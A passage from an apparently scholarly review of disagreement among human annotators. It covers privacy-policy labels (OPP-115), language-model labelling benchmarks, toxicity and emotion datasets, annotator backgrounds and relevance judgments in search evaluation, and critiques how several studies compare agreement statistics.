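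Labelling a sentence about linked accounts can require facts that the text leaves out. *Taking disagreements into consideration* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lists seven sentences from OPP-115 as examples of inconsistent labelling. In one, NYTimes.com invites readers to register or enhance a profile by "linking your Facebook or Google accounts". The newspaper probably receives profile details from Facebook, which would be first-party collection. Facebook probably learns that the reader uses the newspaper's site, which would be third-party collection. The reader can also choose whether to link the accounts. The sentence describes neither flow of information, so the label depends on what a student knows about how such logins work.

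"Sharing Your Information with Other Companies" is a heading from the same list. The wording suggests third party, but some of the assessors labelled it first party. The method may explain part of this disagreement. The students highlighted passages within segments, and Wang and colleagues later split the policies into 13,209 sentences and carried the highlights over. If a student's highlight began at the heading and continued into a paragraph about the site's own practices, the heading would get a first-party label that the student never meant to give it.

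Students also disagreed about whether "You can delete cookies using your browser settings" was a first-party statement. The cookies could be the site's or an advertiser's, and a student could decide that the sentence is only about user choice. Another disputed statement was that visitors can use the site "without sharing personally identifiable information". Assessors have to decide whether a statement about when a site doesn't collect information describes "how and why" it does.

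Wang and colleagues attribute the variation to the deliberate ambiguity and complexity of such texts. That may be true of the account-linking sentence, but the cookie-deletion sentence is a plain instruction that few readers would find confusing, and it becomes ambiguous only when someone has to fit it into these categories.

### Redrawing the boundary

Some of the OPP-115 researchers later tried sharper definitions on a corpus of app privacy policies in English and German. In *A Tale of Two Regulatory Regimes*, Arora, Hosseini and colleagues define the first party as the organisation that published or controls the app, and a third party as any other organisation. This makes the payment company a third party, whoever it works for. The definitions help less with affiliates, because one company may publish an app that another controls. Law students again labelled the policies, three to each,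 and this time they discussed complex cases with the researchers every week.

Agreement was nevertheless lower. Fleiss' kappa was 0.61 in English and 0.52 in German for first party, 0.52 and 0.47 for third party, and only 0.44 and 0.33 for the attribute that records how the information was collected or shared. These figures don't show that the new definitions were worse, because the policies were different, the text was segmented differently, and third-party practices were rarer (14 per cent of English segments, against 21 per cent in OPP-115). But a clearer definition and regular discussion were evidently not enough to make the students agree.

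Brackin (2026), in *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier*, draws the boundary differently, sorting policy text into 14 categories. Segments that focus on cookies and similar technologies go into a tracking category, so the sentence about advertisers' cookies would no longer count as third-party. Segments with words such as "sell" or "sale" go into a category for sales and advertising. "We share your data with advertising partners" could arguably go into either the third-party category or the sales category. It doesn't mention a sale, but Brackin's description of the sales category also includes some sharing for targeted advertising.

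Sharing data can legally count as a sale even if a policy doesn't use that word. *Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) cites a 2022 settlement in which California's attorney general treated Sephora's sharing of data with advertising partners as a sale. If a model classified such sharing as a sale, there would be a good legal argument for its answer, but OPP-115 has no sale category and its reference label would be third party.

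### One clause without the rest of the policy

The law students read each policy from start to finish, so they knew whose policy it was and what the earlier paragraphs had covered. But the tool showed a section heading only with the segment immediately after it, as Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2018) explain in *Towards Automatic Classification of Privacy Policy Text*.

Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on whole segments and on single sentences. Their best average F1 was 0.78 for segments and 0.66 for sentences. They suggest the gap may arise because the students could use the surrounding text, which was unavailable to the sentence classifiers. A sentence's labels may depend on information outside it, such as a previous sentence that identifies "they" as the site's advertisers.

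*LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tests for language models, presents each clause without any surrounding text. It turns nine of the OPP-115 categories into separate yes-or-no tasks about single clauses, leaving out the Other category and any text shorter than ten words. The first-party task has 2,094 clauses, split evenly between yes and no. According to Hazy Research's *opp115_first_party_collection_use*, the model has to answer the question "Does the clause describe how and why a service provider collects user information?"

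The question restates the law students' definition, but the students applied that definition alongside nine other categories. Someone who sees only the question and the clause "Advertisers place cookies on our site to record which pages you view" could reasonably answer yes, since an advertiser is also a service provider. The students had a third-party category for this clause, so the reference answer would be no. The task therefore partly measures whether a model can guess that the third-party category exists.

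Some clauses can't be judged without the surrounding text. The example for the retention task in *LegalBench* begins "The name of the domain from which you access the Internet" and doesn't mention storage. It looks like an item from a list, and the line that introduced the list may have explained what the company stores. If the expected answer is yes, a model that answers no loses credit for reading the clause accurately. The example for the first-party task stops after "we only collect", so it omits what the site collects and why.

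Developers still use these tasks. *Thomson* (2026), a paper about training language models, includes all nine in its evaluation, pools the answers and computes macro F1 over yes and no. Its sample question is whether a clause describes how long a company stores information. The clause states that the company stores and uses information from a social network in accordance with its privacy policy, but gives no period. A pooled score can't show whether a model can distinguish the site from a third party, because errors on that distinction count the same as errors about security or policy changes.

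### Accuracy where the students agreed and where they split

Brackin, a privacy professional, used language models to classify the privacy policies of 123 companies and settled about 280 disputed classifications during the work. Brackin then applied the prompt that came out of it to 3,726 segments of OPP-115, each labelled by three students, to check the models' labels against human ones. Cohen's kappa against the students' majority labels was 0.629. Accuracy was 81.3 per cent on segments where all three students had agreed and 57.7 per cent on disputed ones.

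Brackin points out that 0.629 falls within the range of the students' kappas, 0.49 to 0.91, but this is a lenient standard. The students' kappas measure agreement between individuals on one category at a time, while Brackin's measures a model's agreement with the majority across the whole scheme. A student would also agree more with the majority than with another student, partly because their own vote counts toward the majority. For first party, on the same assumptions as before, a student's kappa would be about 0.88 against the majority, compared with 0.76 against another student.

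Brackin also takes the drop in accuracy as a sign that the method reflects the difficulty of the task and doesn't introduce a systematic bias. But some drop would occur however well the model read the segments. When the students split two to one, one of them disagrees with the majority, so on average they match it 67 per cent of the time. The model was 9 points below that. On unanimous segments the students match the reference label every time, by definition, and the model was almost 19 points below them. The model therefore fell further behind the students on the segments they found easy.

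These mismatches on unanimous segments are the most worth reading. Some may come from Brackin's newer category boundaries, and others from paragraphs that had several labels in OPP-115 if the model gave only one. A few may be the students' oversights. Liu and colleagues found that the students had not labelled a sentence as Data Security even though the payment firm Chase Paymentech promises in it to safeguard the security of information. The rest are errors by the model.

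Two accuracy figures can't separate these causes or rule out systematic bias. A model that put every doubtful case under first party would also do worse on disputed segments. A table showing how often the model mistook each category for another would be a much better test.

Brackin is more cautious about the agreement among three models from different companies. Their Fleiss' kappa on the 123 newer policies was 0.858, higher than the law students' on eight of their ten categories. Brackin treats this as evidence that the procedure is reproducible, not that the labels are correct, because all three models followed the same prompt and probably share training data. OPP-115 has also been public since 2016, so models may have seen some of its labels during training, which would raise their scores on any test that uses it.

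### Setting F1 beside the students' kappa

*A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten OPP-115 policies from popular sites. Unlike LegalBench, it gave the models complete policies. Each model labelled first-party and third-party practices twice, once with a short prompt and once with definitions added. The best F1 scores in the main text are 84.5 per cent for third party and 72.7 per cent for first party, but the appendix lists them as 84.9 and 74.5.

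Aryal and colleagues compare these values with the students' kappa of 76 per cent. They conclude that the models reach an acceptable level of human agreement for third party and fall slightly short of it for first party. Kappa and F1 are on different scales, so the comparison needs a conversion. For assessors who mark a category equally often, the earlier formula relating the two can be rearranged as

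F1 = p + κ(1 − p)

where p is the share of segments that each assessor marks. The shares of segments with a majority label, 27 per cent for first party and 21 per cent for third party, give a rough value for p.

| | First party | Third party |
|---|---|---|
| Students' kappa | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Estimated F1 of one student against another | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Best model F1, main text | 0.727 | 0.845 |
| Best model F1, appendix | 0.745 | 0.849 |

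The conclusion about third-party practices still holds after the conversion, but for first-party practices the models are about 8 to 10 points behind, rather than 2 or 3. Converting in the other direction gives a similar result. Gemini's precision, recall and accuracy with the short prompt imply a kappa of only about 0.68, even though its overall F1 across both categories, 79.4 per cent, is a higher figure than the students' 76.

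Aryal and colleagues also scored the models against each of the nine students who had labelled these ten policies. Gemini's F1 with the short prompt ranged from 66.1 to 80.3 per cent and was above 76 for four of the students. Aryal and colleagues conclude that automated labelling is comparable to adding another human assessor. By the estimate in the table, the F1 between two students would be at least 81 per cent, which is higher than Gemini's F1 with any of the nine.

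The estimate is rough because it applies figures from 115 policies to ten, and some students had labelled only one of those ten. OPP-115 includes each student's annotations, so researchers could compare the models with the students directly by calculating each student's F1 against the others on the same policies.

Aryal and colleagues used the merged data as reference labels. These data keep practices that only one of the three students recorded, so a model can lose recall for leaving out a practice that the other two students also left out.

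Aryal and colleagues suggest that first-party statements are inherently harder for language models because they are often implicit and scattered through a policy. One example they give is a remark that the support team may ask for details about a user's device. But the students' kappa was the same for both categories, and older classifiers trained on the students' labels did better on first party. Wilson and colleagues' best classifier had an F1 of 0.75 for first party and 0.70 for third party. The same type of classifier reached 0.81 and 0.78 in Liu and colleagues' study.

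Those classifiers could learn how the students applied the categories from thousands of labelled segments, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini had only a prompt. The models may therefore have struggled less with the sentences than with the students' unwritten habits. The effect of adding definitions fits this explanation. Gemini found more of the first-party practices that the students had marked, raising its recall from 72.4 to 80.0 per cent, but it also marked many more that they had not, and its precision fell from 76.6 to 66.7 per cent. Gemini may have applied the definition too broadly, or the students may have applied it more narrowly than its wording requires, and F1 would be the same either way.

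## Missing context and differences between assessors

The law students read each privacy policy from the start, so they usually knew whose cookies a sentence was about. People who label online comments often see only a single comment. A widely used definition calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make you leave a discussion". Whether a comment fits this definition can depend on what the previous person wrote and on who is reading it.

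### Comments with and without the conversation

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two separate groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the comment it replied to and the title of the discussion. Three people in each group judged each comment, and the researchers averaged their scores and rounded the result to toxic or non-toxic. The two groups' labels differed on 13 comments, or 5.2 per cent. The group that saw the context labelled nine of these toxic, and the other group labelled the remaining four toxic.

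That percentage looks small because most of the comments were ones that hardly anyone would call toxic. The group without context labelled 11 comments as toxic and the group with context labelled 16, but only 7 comments were on both lists. A system that reproduced one group's labels exactly would have an F1 of 14/27, or 0.52, for toxicity when scored against the other group's labels. Some of this gap would have appeared anyway, since two groups of three people sometimes disagree even when they see the same text. The experiment didn't compare two groups who saw the same text, so it can't show how much of the 5.2 per cent is due to context.

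Two larger experiments followed. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) used 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, an archive of comments on news articles. The original assessors had not seen the parent comment, but five new assessors per comment did. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) re-examined about 8,000 tweets that Menini and colleagues had shown to the same group of assessors twice, three months apart. The assessors first saw each tweet alone, then with up to five earlier tweets.

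| Experiment | Items | Assessors | Yes-or-no labels changed | Main direction with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 Wikipedia comments | separate groups | 5.2% | towards toxic |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 news comments | separate groups | 5.3% | towards non-toxic |
| Menini and colleagues | about 8,000 tweets | same group twice | 12% | towards non-toxic |

Xenos and colleagues also report that the share of assessors who found a comment toxic changed for 33.9 per cent of comments. This figure is much weaker evidence than it seems. They report ten original assessors per comment, but Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, counts only four for 66 per cent of the corpus. Unless they are unanimous, four people can only produce a share of 25, 50 or 75 per cent, and five people 20, 40, 60 or 80, so the two shares differ whenever anyone in either group dissents.

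*Graphically Speaking*, a 2025 paper on detecting abuse in conversations, cites the original experiment as showing that the share of tweets labelled abusive fell from 18 to 10 per cent when assessors saw the context. Since 81 per cent of the changed labels went from toxic to non-toxic, more than half of the tweets labelled toxic without context must have lost that label. One of Anuchitanukul's team then read all 1,070 tweets whose label had changed, and judged that 55 per cent of them needed context. In this person's judgement, the assessors had simply been wrong the first time in 21 per cent and wrong the second time in 10 per cent, perhaps because the context misled them. The remaining 14 per cent were unclear either way. If that reading is right, context mattered for between 6 and 7 per cent of all the tweets, rather than the 12 per cent whose labels changed.

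The experiments also differ on whether context makes comments seem more or less toxic. Many of the tweets contained swearing that, in context, was harmless emphasis in a conversation about food or family. On Wikipedia, context could expose sarcasm. "Great argument!" is polite on its own, but less so as a reply to someone who has just written "you're inherently stupid". Xenos and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the Wikipedia study, although that study found more toxicity with context, both in the 250 comments and in two larger samples of 10,000 each (0.6 per cent without context, 1.5 per cent with it). A benchmark builder therefore can't correct for missing context by lowering every toxicity score slightly.

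Assessors may ignore context even when they are shown it. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues displayed more of the earlier comments, workers tended to ignore all of them. They then showed only the parent comment and asked whether it was less, more or equally toxic compared with the comment being labelled. This probably made workers read the parent, but the comparison may also have made an insult seem milder when the parent was worse.

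Newer datasets include the conversation from the start. For *ToxiREX* (2026), which covers six languages, three assessors judged each comment, which was highlighted in a thread. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had a language model write comments to precede and follow short posts about eight social groups. With this context, labels moved towards toxic for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and away from toxic for the other five groups. But each post was given one harmful and one benign context, so the experiment shows that context can change labels but doesn't measure how often it does so in real conversations.

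Missing context can also distort what researchers conclude about conversations. Yue measured how much more likely a reply is to be toxic when its parent comment is toxic. For the news comments that Xenos's team had relabelled, this ratio rose from 2.48 to 3.36 when the assessors could see the parent. The ratio fell when the language models in the study could see it, so giving a model the conversation does not have the same effect as giving it to human assessors.

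### Words that are quoted, not meant

Xenos and colleagues illustrate missing context with the post "Keep the hell out", which seems hostile until the reader learns that someone had asked for the title of "that 'hell out' movie". Philosophers of language would call this a mention. Speakers use a phrase when they say something with it, and mention it when they talk about the phrase itself or report another person's words. Someone who writes that they deleted a comment calling a group stupid is therefore mentioning the insult.

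The distinction matters most for counterspeech, in which people reply to hateful or false claims. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, collected 1,826 pairs of a harmful statement and a reply to it. The longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged between three and four words. Informal writers often leave out quotation marks, so an assessor who sees only the reply may find a hateful phrase with nothing to show that it is someone else's.

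Gligorić's team tested models, not human assessors. GPT-4 classified 8.9 per cent of the replies to hate speech as hateful. Across hate speech and misinformation, it wrongly flagged 15.8 per cent of the replies in which it had mistaken mention for use, and 4.5 per cent of the others. These rates are now out of date, but they show that the two errors tended to occur together.

In *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024), researchers suspected that quoted hate speech had inflated the toxicity scores of counterspeech in their data, but the scores hardly changed when they removed block quotes and replaced common slurs with "person". The two findings are compatible, because Gligorić's team chose texts in which mentions were common, while the other researchers measured replies as they occurred. The adjustment would also have missed any mention that had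 neither a slur nor a block quote, such as a stereotype repeated to reject it.

Guidelines need a rule for whether mentioning a slur, as opposed to using it, counts. It does if the aim is to find every slur, but usually doesn't if the aim is to find people attacking a group. Without a rule, each assessor has to choose, and the labels will mix both policies.

### GoEmotions

Emotion labels raise the same problems with many more categories. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) presents a dataset of 58,009 Reddit comments, labelled using 27 emotions plus "neutral". Some of the emotions are close in meaning, such as anger and annoyance, or sadness and grief. The 82 assessors, all native English speakers from India, saw the text of each comment but not its author or the subreddit (themed forum) where it was posted.

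Three people labelled each comment. They could select several emotions, but only ones they were reasonably confident the writer had expressed. If they were not certain of any, they were supposed to choose "neutral", so that label covers both comments without emotion and comments whose emotion the assessor couldn't identify with confidence. "Neutral" makes up 26 per cent of the labels.

Agreement varied enormously between emotions. The table gives Cohen's kappa for a selection, along with a word that was especially typical of each emotion.

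| Emotion | Kappa | Typical word |
|---|---|---|
| gratitude | 0.75 | thanks |
| love | 0.56 | love |
| fear | 0.39 | scared |
| anger | 0.31 | hate |
| annoyance | 0.19 | annoying |
| realization | 0.16 | realize |
| nervousness | 0.14 | nervous |
| grief | 0.10 | died |

Rarity explains some of this, since assessors chose admiration 30 times as often as grief. But fear, which is fairly rare, has twice the kappa of annoyance, which is common. Demszky's team noticed that agreement was highest for emotions with strong verbal cues and suggested that others "may require more context to be interpreted". They didn't test this by showing assessors the subreddit or the parent comment.

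When the first three assessors had no emotion in common, two more labelled the comment. At least two people then agreed on a label for 94 per cent of comments, but the hardest comments had more chances to reach that standard because five people labelled them. For their own experiments, the researchers kept every label that at least two people had chosen. Two votes are a majority on a comment with three assessors but a minority on a disputed comment with five, so the reference label is weakest where people disagreed most.

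Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling, claims that 30 per cent of GoEmotions is severely mislabelled. It asked its own workers whether the original emotion was reasonably accurate for 1,000 random comments, and counted strong errors in 308. Some of the labels it quotes are hard to defend, such as annoyance for "hell yeah my brother" and love for "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." The company blames the errors on assessors not seeing the subreddit and not knowing American slang, but its check can't separate the effects of the two.

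The 30 per cent figure needs a lot of caution, because Surge AI had a commercial interest in finding errors and reports neither how many workers judged each comment nor how far they agreed. One of its 25 examples is the comment "[NAME] wept", which was labelled as sadness but which the company takes to be the idiom "Jesus wept". Demszky's team masked the names after the assessors had seen them and before publication, so the assessors had more information about this comment than anyone who read the published text. The examples show that plain misreadings exist, but an independent group would have to repeat the check to establish how common they are.

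Some of the disagreement comes from differences between assessors rather than from slang or lost context. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, compared each GoEmotions assessor with the others who had labelled the same comments. Half of the 76 assessors with enough data were within about 0.12 labels per comment of their colleagues. A few chose far more labels, including one who chose almost two more per comment than the rest. Assessors also drew the boundaries between particular emotions differently. For example, some combined anger and annoyance more often than their general habits would predict, while others kept them apart. The share of comments that an assessor marked as very unclear ranged from zero to 12.6 per cent.

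Öhman's team also found that when one assessor chose fear for a sentence in Hemingway's novel, another chose anticipation about one and a half times as often as usual. But individual assessors gave the same sentence both labels less often than chance would predict. They seem to have treated fear and anticipation as alternative readings of approaching danger, so allowing several labels per sentence didn't remove the disagreement.

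### Assessors' backgrounds

All the GoEmotions assessors came from one country, so these differences in habit can't be differences between nationalities. Other researchers have deliberately compared groups. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people in the United States to judge the safety of 350 conversations in which somebody had tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad answer. The researchers balanced recruitment across age and ethnic groups and removed 19 people for careless work. The remaining 104 each judged all 350 conversations, answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and policy. A "yes" to any question counted as a verdict of unsafe.

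A safety expert had also labelled each conversation, and five others had checked the label. The crowd's majority disagreed with the expert label on 34 per cent of conversations: in 30 per cent the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4 per cent the reverse. A system that always matched the crowd's majority would therefore be only 66 per cent accurate against the expert labels. Random mistakes would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided pattern. The experts, who write safety guidelines professionally, were probably applying a stricter standard.

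*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) reports that neither ethnicity nor gender alone had a clear effect on chatbot safety ratings when other characteristics were held constant, but the two together did. Among Asian assessors, women reported fewer safety risks than men, while among White and South Asian assessors, women reported more. Comparing all women with all men would have largely averaged out these opposite differences.

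Suvarna's team compared ratings from members of the group that a post was about with ratings from people outside it. The study used 828 assessors, with three from each side rating each post, and the two sides disagreed on 27.5 per cent of 6,822 posts. Agreement within the dataset was low, with an alpha between 0.30 and 0.47 depending on the group. In a simple model with that much agreement, where 40 per cent of posts are toxic, two panels of three drawn from the same population would disagree on somewhat more than a fifth of posts. Most of the 27.5 per cent could therefore be ordinary variation between small panels.

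The direction of the disagreement is better evidence of a group difference, because chance differences between panels would not consistently go in one direction. Outsiders called posts toxic more often overall, especially posts about women, Black people and LGBTQ+ people, but they rated posts about Asians as less toxic than Asian assessors did.

### Variation between groups and within them

Two groups can differ on average even though most of the variation is between individuals. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 55 per cent of one and 45 per cent of the other call a chatbot's reply unsafe. For yes-or-no votes, the total variance is p(1 − p), where p is the overall share of "unsafe" votes, so here it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variance between the groups is the average squared distance of each group's share from p, which is 0.05², or 0.0025. Group membership therefore accounts for 1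 per cent of the variance, and differences between people in the same group account for the other 99 per cent. Majority votes would still label the reply unsafe in the first group and safe in the second.

This helps to explain why the literature can seem contradictory. Xu and Jurgens cite many studies in which gender, race or politics affected labels for toxicity and hate speech, but also work in which adding demographic information to models improved them little. Assessors' beliefs may be more informative than their demographic categories. In one study in the survey, moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture did, and in others, attitudes to race were associated with how people judged African American English. Xu and Jurgens warn against assuming that an individual will answer as their group does on average.

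A dataset can separate the two kinds of variation only if several people from each group label the same items and the published data record who they were. DICES allows this analysis because every assessor rated every conversation. With three people per side, as in *ModelCitizens*, one unusual person can change a group's label for a post. Basile and colleagues describe a polarization index that compares agreement within groups to agreement between them. It is high when each group agrees on a different label, and low when people disagree regardless of group.

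### Which view the instructions ask for

Assessors can be instructed to apply a rule, such as "a quoted slur doesn't count", or to report their own reactions. Röttger and colleagues named these approaches prescriptive and descriptive annotation. Under prescriptive instructions, a label that departs from the rule means that the assessor made an error or the rule is unclear. The labels can show whether a system applies the policy, but not whether the public accepts it. Under descriptive instructions, two people can give different answers and both be right. The labels estimate what share of a population finds a comment toxic, provided that the assessors resemble that population. A system whose label differs from the majority's has failed to predict the usual reaction, but it hasn't necessarily misinterpreted the comment.

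Many datasets mix assessors' personal reactions with facts about the item. When toxicity is defined as something "likely to make you leave", assessors report a personal reaction, but the majority vote is then treated as a fact about the comment. GoEmotions assessors judged which emotion the writer expressed, which has an answer in principle, although nobody asked the writers. Suvarna's team asked everyone whether a post would be toxic to the group it was about. Outsiders can be wrong about that in a way they can't be wrong about their own reactions, so it makes sense that the team used the group members' ratings as the reference labels.

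Much of what researchers call subjectivity may come from badly defined tasks. If nobody has said whether quotations count, whose reaction matters or what happened earlier in the conversation, people will fill the gaps differently, and their disagreement reveals little about their values. Xu and Jurgens mention a study of offensive language in which task design and personal bias together caused most of the disagreement. In the rereading of the tweets, plain mistakes also accounted for 31 per cent of the changed labels. Aroyo and colleagues themselves write that they can't yet fully distinguish sincere differences of belief from careless ratings, poor task design or bad items.

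Basile and colleagues reply that people with identical instructions still differ over what is hateful, and that some of them form groups that agree internally but disagree with each other. Confusion alone is unlikely to produce that pattern. A stricter definition can also raise agreement by ruling out one side's reading. If a guideline says that mock insults between friends are never toxic, assessors can follow it consistently while some of them still find the insults hurtful. The rule may be reasonable for a moderation policy, but the labels no longer show how those assessors felt.

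Both arguments are partly right. A team could measure how much each one explains by giving the same comments, with the conversation attached, to comparable groups under the two kinds of instruction. Disagreement that disappears under the rule came from either confusion or a difference of opinion that the rule overrode. Asking the descriptive group again some weeks later would help distinguish the two, much as the second round did in VariErr.

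## Relevance judgments in search evaluation

Since the 1960s, search researchers have given the same items to several assessors. Assessors judge whether a document would help the person who typed the query, usually a stranger, rather than applying a fixed rule or reporting a personal reaction. They disagree a great deal, so researchers have long asked whether the disagreement changes which search system scores best.

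### How a test collection works

A search test collection consists of documents, topics and relevance judgments. Many collections come from TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises. A topic describes what somebody wants to know. In an example from Hagen, Potthast and Stein (2023), the query is "pet therapy" and the short description is a question about how therapists use animals and what the benefits are. A longer narrative specifies what the assessor should count as relevant, such as details of programmes, success rates and laws.

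Nobody can read millions of documents for every topic, so the organisers use pooling, which Voorhees describes in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*. Each participating system submits a ranked list of documents. The organisers combine the top 100 from each list into a pool, remove duplicates and have an assessor judge the remaining documents. Documents outside the pool count as not relevant. One assessor usually judges all the pooled documents for a topic, in order of document number, without knowing which systems found a document or how high they ranked it.

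Older collections have yes-or-no judgments, while many newer ones have grades, for instance from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). A common score for graded judgments is nDCG@10, which looks at a system's first ten results. In a simple version, with gᵢ for the grade of the result at rank i,

DCG@10 = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to 10

and nDCG@10 is this sum divided by the highest value that any ordering could reach. Suppose an assessor gives passage X a 3, passage Y a 1 and everything else a 0. A system that lists X and then Y scores 1, and a system that lists Y and then X scores 0.80. If another assessor swaps the two grades, the systems swap scores.

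The organisers rank systems by their average score over all topics. Voorhees warns that the score itself means little, because it changes when the assessor changes. The collection is only meant to show which system is better.

### Relevant to whom?

This method assumes that each document's relevance is independent of the others, that the searcher's need stays the same, and that one set of judgments can represent all users. These assumptions are rarely true. If two articles give the same facts about pet therapy, the second is useless to someone who has just read the first, but both count as relevant. An introduction to the subject may help a student but waste a therapist's time.

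In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) asked assessors to write down what they thought the searcher wanted. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one assessor imagined someone whose sibling had cerebral palsy and who wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined a reader who already knew the medical terms and needed only the link between the two conditions. The second assessor rejected nearly every passage. Both readings are reasonable, and nothing in the query favours either.

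Demeester, Aly and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement*, treat a relevance label as a prediction about users. Their model uses documents that two assessors have judged to estimate the probability that a random user would find a result relevant, given the grade that one assessor chose. This works only if assessors can put themselves in the place of users.

*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) reports how much relevance assessors disagreed on the TREC-4 collection. The original assessors found an estimated 8.2 per cent of the pooled documents relevant, and a second assessor agreed on only about half of these (4.2 per cent of the pool). The second assessor also found another 4.8 per cent of the pool relevant, so more than half of the documents the second assessor called relevant were labelled not relevant in the official data.

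### One assessor, two answers

An assessor's own standard can also change during the work. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, measured this by comparing assessors' judgments of near-identical documents in TREC pools, such as mirrored web pages and repeated newswire stories. Assessors had sometimes judged the same text twice for the same topic without realising it, so nobody had to be asked to repeat a task.

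Among duplicate pairs with at least one copy marked relevant, assessors gave the two copies different yes-or-no labels in 15 to 19 per cent of cases, depending on the collection. With three grades, the figure rose to 24 per cent in the largest collection. Most of the differences were between "not relevant" and "partially relevant". The manual checks suggested that only about 3 per cent of the pairs weren't true duplicates.

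Inconsistent pairs were further apart in the judging order than consistent pairs in all five groups of collections, and the difference was statistically significant in three. In TREC-6, an average of 133 documents separated the two documents in an inconsistent pair, compared with 32 for a consistent pair. Assessors were more consistent if they had seen similar documents in between, which may have reminded them of their earlier decision.

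Scholer and colleagues also found that assessors were more likely to mark a document relevant straight after marking another one relevant, an effect they call inertia. In one web collection, assessors marked 20 per cent of all documents relevant, but 42 per cent of those that came straight after a relevant one. Relevant documents may have been next to each other in the list, so the researchers looked at duplicates again. Assessors switched a duplicate to "relevant" 3 per cent of the time overall and 8 per cent of the time straight after another relevant document. This is better evidence of inertia, since the text had not changed.

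The order in which assessors judge documents can also affect comparisons between systems. Scholer and colleagues split each topic's relevant documents into those judged early and those judged late, then ranked the systems with each half. In six of the eight years tested, the two rankings agreed much less than rankings from random halves did, and only three to eight of the top ten systems were the same. But document numbers in the older collections group articles by newspaper or agency, so the early and late halves came from different sources. The result shows that the halves aren't interchangeable, though a change in the assessors' standards may explain only part of the difference.

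Assessors may be more consistent when they search for relevant documents and judge the results as they appear. The assessors on a team that worked this way for TREC-6 contradicted themselves on 8 per cent of duplicate pairs, against 16 per cent for the official assessors. Similar documents tend to appear close together in search results, so assessors have less time to forget their earlier judgments.

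### Low agreement, stable rankings

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) is the best-known test of whether disagreement matters. Two further assessors rejudged a sample of documents for each TREC-4 topic. According to NIST, 14 people took part in all. With three assessors' judgments for each of 48 topics, there are 3⁴⁸ ways to pick one assessor per topic, and each choice gives a complete set of judgments. Voorhees ranked the systems with many of these sets and compared the rankings.

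The usual measure for such comparisons is Kendall's tau. It looks at every pair of systems and asks whether two rankings put them in the same order. If C pairs are in the same order and D are reversed, then, leaving ties aside,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, opposite rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0. The share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ)/2.

Parry and colleagues summarise Voorhees's results as an overlap (intersection over union) of 0.36 and a tau of 0.890. This tau means that only 5.5 per cent of system pairs changed order, even though the assessors agreed on little more than a third of the documents that at least one of them judged relevant.

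Other accounts give different figures because the study used more than one collection. For TREC-4, *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* reports overlaps of 0.42 and 0.49 with the original assessor and an average tau of 0.938, which NIST also gives. With 33 systems, that tau corresponds to about 16 reversals among 528 pairs of systems. The tau of 0.890 probably comes from TREC-6, where Voorhees compared the official judgments with those of a university team. The TREC-4 overlaps are too high for the pool as a whole, because the sample contained most of the relevant documents but few of the nonrelevant ones. Correcting for this lowers them to about 0.30 and 0.35.

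The share of duplicate pairs that an assessor judged consistently was between 0.81 and 0.85. This is the same ratio as overlap, but it compares two judgments by the same person. Inconsistency within one person can therefore explain only a small part of the disagreement between people. However, the two copies were often close together in the list, which makes it easier to judge them consistently.

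System rankings can stay stable despite so much disagreement because they depend on differences between systems' scores. A strict assessor lowers every system's score on a topic, but the part of the drop that all systems share doesn't change their order. The rest changes the gap between two systems, and may favour one on this topic and the other on the next. If these effects are independent across topics, averaging over T topics divides their typical size by √T.

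Suppose a new assessor typically changes the gap between two systems by 0.10 on a single topic. Over 48 topics, the average gap typically changes by 0.10/√48, or about 0.014. Two systems that are 0.05 apart will almost never swap ranks, but two that are only 0.01 apart will swap about a quarter of the time.

### Errors that lean in one direction

Averaging doesn't remove errors that favour the same systems on every topic. Carterette and Soboroff (2010), in *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, simulated assessors who made such systematic errors, using methods from a TREC track with a very large number of topics and few judgments for each. They were concerned about the effects of replacing supervised assessors with crowd workers. They found that averages were robust, but that the errors could greatly affect the ranking of systems.

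The simulated assessors have recognisable faults. An optimistic assessor marks too many documents relevant, and a pessimistic one marks too few. Unenthusiastic and lazy assessors take too little care. Each label from a "Markovian" assessor depends on the previous one, much like the inertia in the TREC data.

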